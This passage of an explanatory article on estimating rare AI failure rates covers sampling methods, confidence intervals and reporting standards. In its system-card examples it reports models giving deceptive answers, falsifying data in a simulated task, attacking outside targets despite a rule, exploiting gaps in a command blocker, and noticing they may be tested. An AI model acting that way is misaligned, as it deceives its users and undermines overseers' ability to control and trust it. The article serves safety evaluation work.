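Although the forecast and the outcome agree, both rates could be wrong, because the same judge labelled both sets of answers and any failure it consistently misses would be missing from both. The data also exclude business customers, programmers who connect to the model directly, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The simulation covers only the next answer in each conversation.

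### One answer for each of many conversations

Drawing one answer per conversation is the most efficient way to estimate the overall rate. The variance formula given earlier for M prompts with N answers each was (τ² + s²/N)/M. With a fixed total of B answers, this becomes

τ²/M + s²/B.

The first term, which comes from differences between prompts, is smallest when each answer is to a different prompt. The second term is the same however the evaluator divides the answers among prompts. OpenAI's sample for GPT-5.4 had about 700,000 conversations. A failure with an overall rate of 10 in 100,000 would appear about 70 times in a sample of that size, giving a relative error of about 12%.

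The same data give almost no information about any one conversation. A single clean answer rules out only failure probabilities above 95%. The 70 failures also can't show whether the risk is spread evenly or concentrated in a few conversations, as with models A and B earlier. The evaluator could find out by drawing 20 new answers to each of the 70 flagged conversations. If every conversation had a failure probability of 0.0001, the 1,400 new answers would probably contain no failures. If one conversation in 5,000 failed half the time and the rest never did, about 700 of the new answers would fail.

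OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. It used roughly 200,000 conversations from each of the three earlier models, so a failure at that rate would appear about once per model on average. At a billion messages a day, the same failure would happen 5,000 times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for this with weights, which could lower the limit. This wouldn't help with failures that occur only in situations the old conversations don't contain.

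### Random prompts with one answer each

Some researchers make the prompt random but use greedy decoding, so that each prompt has only one answer. They then estimate the share of prompts that fail. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, pose this problem for very small models with one, two or four layers. Their prompts are random strings of tokens, for example tokens from Python code followed by a colon, and the event is the model producing a particular next token. They ran about four billion prompts for each combination of model and prompt type to find events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

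Two of the methods apply importance sampling to prompts instead of answers. One raises the probability of input tokens that tend to increase the target token's score, treating each position separately. The other changes one token of the prompt at a time in a guided random walk, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter. The first worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

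A third method can estimate the probability without finding any prompt that produces the event. It splits the model's internal activations for each prompt into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about four billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method was less accurate than importance sampling, but Wu and Hilton point out that searching for a prompt would fail if the model computed a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input irreversibly. Treating the output as random would still give the right probability, even though nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output.

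Combining the parts freely assumes that they are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* found that this recombination method tends to overestimate the rarest events, while importance sampling often finds no examples and returns zero. The paper instead applies multilevel splitting to the activations, measuring how close an activation is to the event by the gap between the target token's score and the highest other score. On a log scale, splitting had smaller errors than recombination for all three models. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. Splitting also assumes a distribution for the activations, and a poor fit caused some severe underestimates.

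Importance sampling over prompts has also worked on larger models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), named after the engineering standard of 99.999% success, estimates how often a model answers a mathematics problem wrongly when only the problem's numbers change and are drawn at random. The researchers found that a few inputs cause most of the errors. On one problem, certain values, such as those that required multiplying 35 by 43, accounted for about 82% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. By sampling such inputs more often, the researchers needed up to 156 times fewer answers than with ordinary random sampling. The saving depends on failures being concentrated in inputs that the evaluator can identify.

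RareTrap, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, only requires sending prompts and reading answers. It turns random numbers into strings of 40 tokens from another model's vocabulary, then uses splitting to find strings that lead to extremely long or repetitive answers. Using at most 3,700 answers from each model, it estimated the probability of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens as 0.013 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0003 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These two models sampled their answers at random, so the estimates reflect randomness in both the prompts and the answers. In all four comparisons with direct sampling on open models, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling, but the researchers don't claim accuracy for much rarer events.

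RareTrap's probabilities apply to its artificial prompts, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use. Switching the model that supplied the vocabulary lowered one estimate for Nvidia's Nemotron Nano from 0.55 to 0.009. The prompts are also unlike ordinary messages, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

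## Stating uncertainty in safety claims

Developers publish safety test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Many of the failure rates in them are very low or zero, and the same rate can mean different things. OpenAI's card for o1 (2024) gives a rate of 0.17%, based on a monitoring model that flagged 180 of 102,443 answers to synthetic prompts as deceptive. The same rate appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task. The o1 figure is an average over many prompts with about one answer each, so it gives almost no information about any single prompt. The Astra figure is close to being the failure probability of one prompt.

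The table gives 95% intervals for these and other published counts, assuming the runs were independent. For results with no failures, it gives the one-sided upper bound.

| Result | Failures | 95% interval or bound | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, answers flagged as deceptive | 180 in 102,443 | 0.15% to 0.20% | Pool of synthetic prompts |
| o4-mini, misgrading | 0 in 2,800 | At most 0.11% | Depends on how the runs were divided |
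| Astra, falsified data | 17 in 10,000 | 0.099% to 0.27% | One simulated task |
| Astra, same task, with the harm of false data explained | 0 in 20,000 | At most 0.015% | One simulated task |
| Astra, attacks on outside targets despite a rule against internet access | 2 in 500 | 0.05% to 1.4% | Pool of simulated security challenges |
| Astra, serious misbehaviour in coding | 34 in 54,218 | 0.04% to 0.09% | Pool of OpenAI employees' tasks |
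| Astra, misbehaviour as part of a wider plan | 0 in 54,218 | At most 0.006% | Pool of OpenAI employees' tasks |

Reichherzer and colleagues cite the o4-mini result from Schoen and colleagues' 2025 study of training against scheming. The bound of 0.11% applies to a single prompt only if all 2,800 runs used that prompt. If the runs were spread evenly over 28 prompts, 0.11% would bound the average failure probability across those prompts. Each prompt would have only 100 runs, all without failures, so its own bound would be about 3%.

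The intervals cover only sampling error, which is often the smaller source of uncertainty. Of the 180 flagged o1-preview answers, 91 withheld information because of a policy the model had made up, 43 contained apparently deliberate fabrications, and 46 had mostly harmless explanations. Counting only the 43 lowers the rate from 0.17% to 0.04%, a factor of four, while the interval around 0.17% extends only about 15% either way. OpenAI also reports that the monitor was 92% accurate on a small test set. That figure combines missed deceptions with false alarms, so a reader can't use it to correct the rate.

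Zero observed failures can't support an upper bound on the failure rate unless the number of runs is known. One of the Astra tests begins just after a second model has blocked a risky command, and Astra never tried to get around the block. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, exploited gaps in the blocking system in 0.3% of runs. A rate that rounds to 0.3% requires at least 286 runs. The upper bound on Astra's failure rate would be about 1% if it also had 286 runs, but 0.03% if it had 10,000. A printed rate of 0.0% may not be a true zero, since one failure in 2,500 runs also rounds to 0.0%.

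Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. For example, one test with no failures gave Astra only two planted computer services to attack, so it is limited evidence about other targets. Apollo Research is also cautious about its own low rates, because Astra said it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. More samples from the same tests would not remove the doubt about whether Astra behaves the same way outside them.

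### What a claim about one prompt needs

Anyone who wants to check or reuse a failure probability needs the following:

- the exact prompt, including the system prompt, and the model version
- the temperature and any other settings that affect the answers
- the number of samples and the number of failures, as well as the percentage
- the judge, the cut-off it used, and its error rates on answers that people have checked
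- the method of estimation and the interval.

A log scale suits the interval best because errors in small probabilities are easier to understand as factors. With two failures in 500 runs, the raw rate is 0.4%, and the interval runs from about an eighth of that rate to three and a half times that rate. Writing the interval as 0.4% plus or minus a single number would either include negative values or hide how low the true rate might be. If there are no failures, the interval has no lower end on a log scale, so a chart should show the result as an upper bound with an arrow pointing down.

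*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reports that standard intervals also leave out the effects of prompt wording, temperature and choice of judge, so their coverage gets worse as the amount of data grows. An evaluator can show how much the choice of judge affects the result by repeating part of the test with a second judge and reporting both results.

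Estimates that don't come from simple counting need more information:

| Method | What to add |
|---|---|
| Partial pooling | The prior or fitted distribution, the estimate it gives a prompt with no failures, and the raw counts |
| Importance sampling | The effective sample size of the failing answers, the results of repeated runs, and the result from a second proposal model |
| Extrapolation | The range of the measured points, the distance from there to the target, and the estimated slope |

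Without the raw counts, a reader can't tell that a pooled estimate, such as the 0.5% for clean prompts in the earlier beta-binomial example, comes mostly from data on other prompts.

Default settings can also be unsuitable for rare events. The software in *Knowing When to Stop* uses a prior for the typical success rate in a group of test items, which is a normal distribution on the log-odds scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. This prior puts the probability that the typical rate is below 1% at about one in 900, and the probability that it is below 0.1% at about two in a million. That is reasonable for a test on which most models score between 5% and 95%. For rare failures with few samples, it would make the estimates too high, so an evaluator should change the prior and report the change.

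Repeated runs of importance sampling with the same proposal distribution show whether a few large weights dominate the estimate, but they can all miss the same form of failure. A second proposal, built differently, has a better chance of finding what the first one misses. If the two estimates differ by more than sampling error can explain, the evaluator should publish both and read the sampled failures, since an average would hide the disagreement.

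A report that extrapolates should show how far the line runs beyond the data. In the first attempt by Reichherzer and colleagues, the line covered 1.5 units with data and four units without data, and it had already stopped fitting a little above the measured points. A unit on this scale also means a different amount of change for each fine-tuned model. Failure rates for six fine-tuned versions of one model lined up much better when the researchers plotted them against the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model, so a report should give that divergence too.

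### Claims about many prompts

If an evaluator publishes a separate 95% interval for each of 1,000 prompts, about 50 of the intervals will miss the true failure probability even when the method is exactly right, and nobody will know which ones. This is acceptable for describing the prompts in general, but not for approving them one by one.

Suppose the limit is 1% and a prompt passes if 299 answers are all clean. If all 1,000 prompts were exactly at the limit, about 50 would pass by luck. To keep the chance of even one wrong approval below 5%, the correction mentioned earlier allows each prompt an error of 0.005%. The number of clean answers n then has to satisfy

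(1 − limit)^n ≤ 0.00005.

| Limit for every prompt | Clean answers for one prompt alone | Clean answers per prompt, corrected for 1,000 prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 986 | 986,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,899 | 9.9 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 99,030 | 99 million |

The correction multiplies the number of answers needed per prompt by only 3.3, because the chance of seeing no failures falls exponentially with the number of answers. Most of the required sampling comes from having to test every prompt separately.

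An evaluator can avoid the correction by making a single claim about the whole set. Suppose the evaluator decides in advance to claim that no prompt has a failure probability above 1%, but only if every prompt gives 299 clean answers. The evaluator will make a false claim only if a prompt above the limit still gives 299 clean answers, which has a chance of less than 5%. The claim is therefore sound at 95% confidence without any correction.

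In practice, evaluators can almost never make the claim under this rule. Even if every prompt had a failure probability of one in 100,000, a thousand times below the limit, the 299,000 answers would include about three failures on average, and the chance of seeing no failures would be 5%. A workable plan must specify beforehand what happens after a failure. For example, with the correction for 1,000 prompts, a prompt can have one failure and still pass if the evaluator draws about 1,250 answers to it.

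An evaluator who makes a claim about untested prompts also needs to explain how they chose the tested ones. Kawano and colleagues recommend a probability sample, in which every item has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Conversations that reach a reviewer because of a complaint or an automatic flag don't meet this condition, and the evaluator can't tell from the labels alone how much the selection distorts the result.

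### Accept, reject or undetermined

Release decisions often compare a failure probability with a limit. The simplest rule accepts the model if the best estimate is below the limit and rejects it otherwise. A rule based on an interval has three outcomes:

- accept if the whole interval is below the limit
- reject if the whole interval is above it
- otherwise, call the result undetermined.

The two rules disagree on some of the published results. The table uses a 0.1% limit as an illustration, since the developers set no such limit for these tests.

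| Result | Best-estimate rule | Interval rule |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 180 in 102,443 | Reject | Reject |
| Astra, 17 in 10,000 | Reject | Undetermined |
| o4-mini, 0 in 2,800 | Accept | Undetermined |
| Astra, 0 in 20,000 | Accept | Accept |

An undetermined result means the test was too small to show whether the failure probability is above or below the limit. More samples usually settle it, but the number needed depends on how close the true value is to the limit. If a prompt's failure probability is 0.5% and the limit is 1%, a test that requires 299 answers with no failures would accept the prompt only 22% of the time. A test with 3,000 answers that allows up to 20 failures would accept it about 92% of the time, and would accept a prompt at the limit less than 5% of the time. If the true value is almost exactly at the limit, no practical number of samples will settle it.

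The evaluator has to fix the sample size in advance or use a method designed for repeated looks at the data. Someone who computes an ordinary confidence interval after every batch and stops as soon as it falls below the limit will accept too many bad models, because a chance run of samples with few failures is enough to end the test.

### Upper bounds and best estimates

A best estimate of a rare failure's probability from a small sample is often too low, because the sample usually contains no failures and so gives a raw rate of zero. The error grows when someone uses the same data to choose the option that looks best.

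Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested models that sort requests into categories and report their confidence. Software can act on the confident decisions and pass the rest to a person, with a promise that, for example, 95% of the automatic decisions will be right. When Brom set the confidence threshold by best estimate, the promise failed in 147 of 190 evaluations. It never failed with Learn then Test, a procedure that accepts a threshold only if a statistical test supports it. A simpler rule based on a lower bound for accuracy let the software decide more cases on average than Learn then Test in 128 of the evaluations, but without the same guarantee. Tests of 60 variants showed that the benefit came from using a bound, not from the choice of prior.

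These accuracies are far from the range of rare failures, but the reason the guarantees failed applies there too. A bound protects against an unlucky sample but not against a change in what people send. When Brom tried new items from another source, the rules that used bounds, including Learn then Test, missed their guarantee in two cases out of six. One model whose threshold was set on English text met a 95% guarantee in only 8 of 51 other language versions.

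One can reasonably object to relying on upper bounds because, with 20 answers per prompt, even a model that never fails gets an upper bound of 13.9%. A regulator who required a bound below 0.1% would find every model unproven, and a developer who had made a model much safer would get no credit for it. Adding upper bounds across prompts also gives a total that is far too high. If 1,000 prompts each give 20 clean answers, the separate bounds add up to 139 expected failures when the model answers each prompt once. Taken together, the same 20,000 clean answers put the expected number below 0.15.

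A best estimate of 0% is the same after 20 answers without a failure as after 20,000, so it doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. A pooled estimate can obscure the uncertainty even more, because it gives a plausible number for a prompt that was never tested.

An upper bound is better for deciding whether to allow something irreversible, because false reassurance would do much more harm than a delay. A best estimate is better for forecasting the total number of failures, deciding which prompts to fix first or comparing two models. A comparison still needs an interval. OpenAI reports that Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour in coding than GPT-5.6 Sol (34 against 73 on the same tasks). If the two counts are treated as independent, a plausible range for the true reduction is about 30% to 69%. That is good evidence of an improvement, although the absolute rate depends on a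 monitor that may miss some misbehaviour in both models.

Publishing the counts along with the estimate lets each reader calculate whichever figure suits their decision.

### Official guidance

Government bodies now recommend intervals, but their advice mostly concerns tests of what models can do. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. The guide recommends running several trials per item and reporting standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. It also recommends checking automatic judges against human judgements on a representative sample and keeping full logs with the model version, provider and settings. For assessing risk, it suggests worst-case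 statistics instead of averages. It advises evaluators to tune their prompts and settings on different items from those used for the final result, which prevents the kind of selection error that Brom measured.

The guide does not cover testing how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, trying to break its safeguards, or interpreting results, so it does not apply to most claims about rare failures.

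NIST, the US standards agency, announced a draft guide to benchmark tests in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft has a section on analysing and reporting results, and was open for comment until 31 March 2026. NIST expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of test later.

The other document, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026), distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's average on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its average on the wider population of similar questions. The usual interval, based on the spread of scores across questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. The same distinction applies to failure rates. For Model B in the earlier example, which fails half the time on two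 prompts in every thousand, an interval for the tested prompts alone would be about 30% narrower than one for all similar prompts.

NIST also tested hierarchical models, of the same general kind as the binomial model with a logit link, on results from 22 language models. The hierarchical models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but they require more assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose. They also separated differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, the language models scored about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic questions, but on the table problems their accuracy varied more from question to question and their answers to the same question were more consistent.

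The UK AI Security Institute's software in *Knowing When to Stop* also uses hierarchical models for its group intervals. It requires the items within a group to be exchangeable and the evaluator to present them in random order. If the easy items come first, for example, the test may stop before it reaches the difficult ones.

### A weak claim rewritten

Consider this statement about a model that manages customers' files:

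> In extensive testing, the model never deleted a customer's files.

It doesn't give the prompt, the number of runs or the way anyone checked for deletions. A sound version, with invented numbers, could read:

> Version 2.1 gave 3,000 independent answers to the attached prompt, at temperature 1 and with the attached system prompt. A program checked each answer for commands that delete customer files and flagged none. In a separate check, the program caught 190 of 200 known failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 0.14%. This bound applies only to this wording, these settings and this model version, and the test can't distinguish between true values of 0.1%, 0.0001% and zero.

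The bound splits the permitted 5% error equally between uncertainty about the answers and uncertainty about the judge. The judge would flag fewer than 0.123% of answers, and it catches at least 91% of failures, each with 97.5% confidence. Dividing 0.123% by 91% gives an upper bound of 0.135% on the failure rate, assuming the model's own failures are no harder to spot than the 200 known ones. To bring the bound below 0.1% with the same judge, the evaluator would need about 4,100 clean answers.
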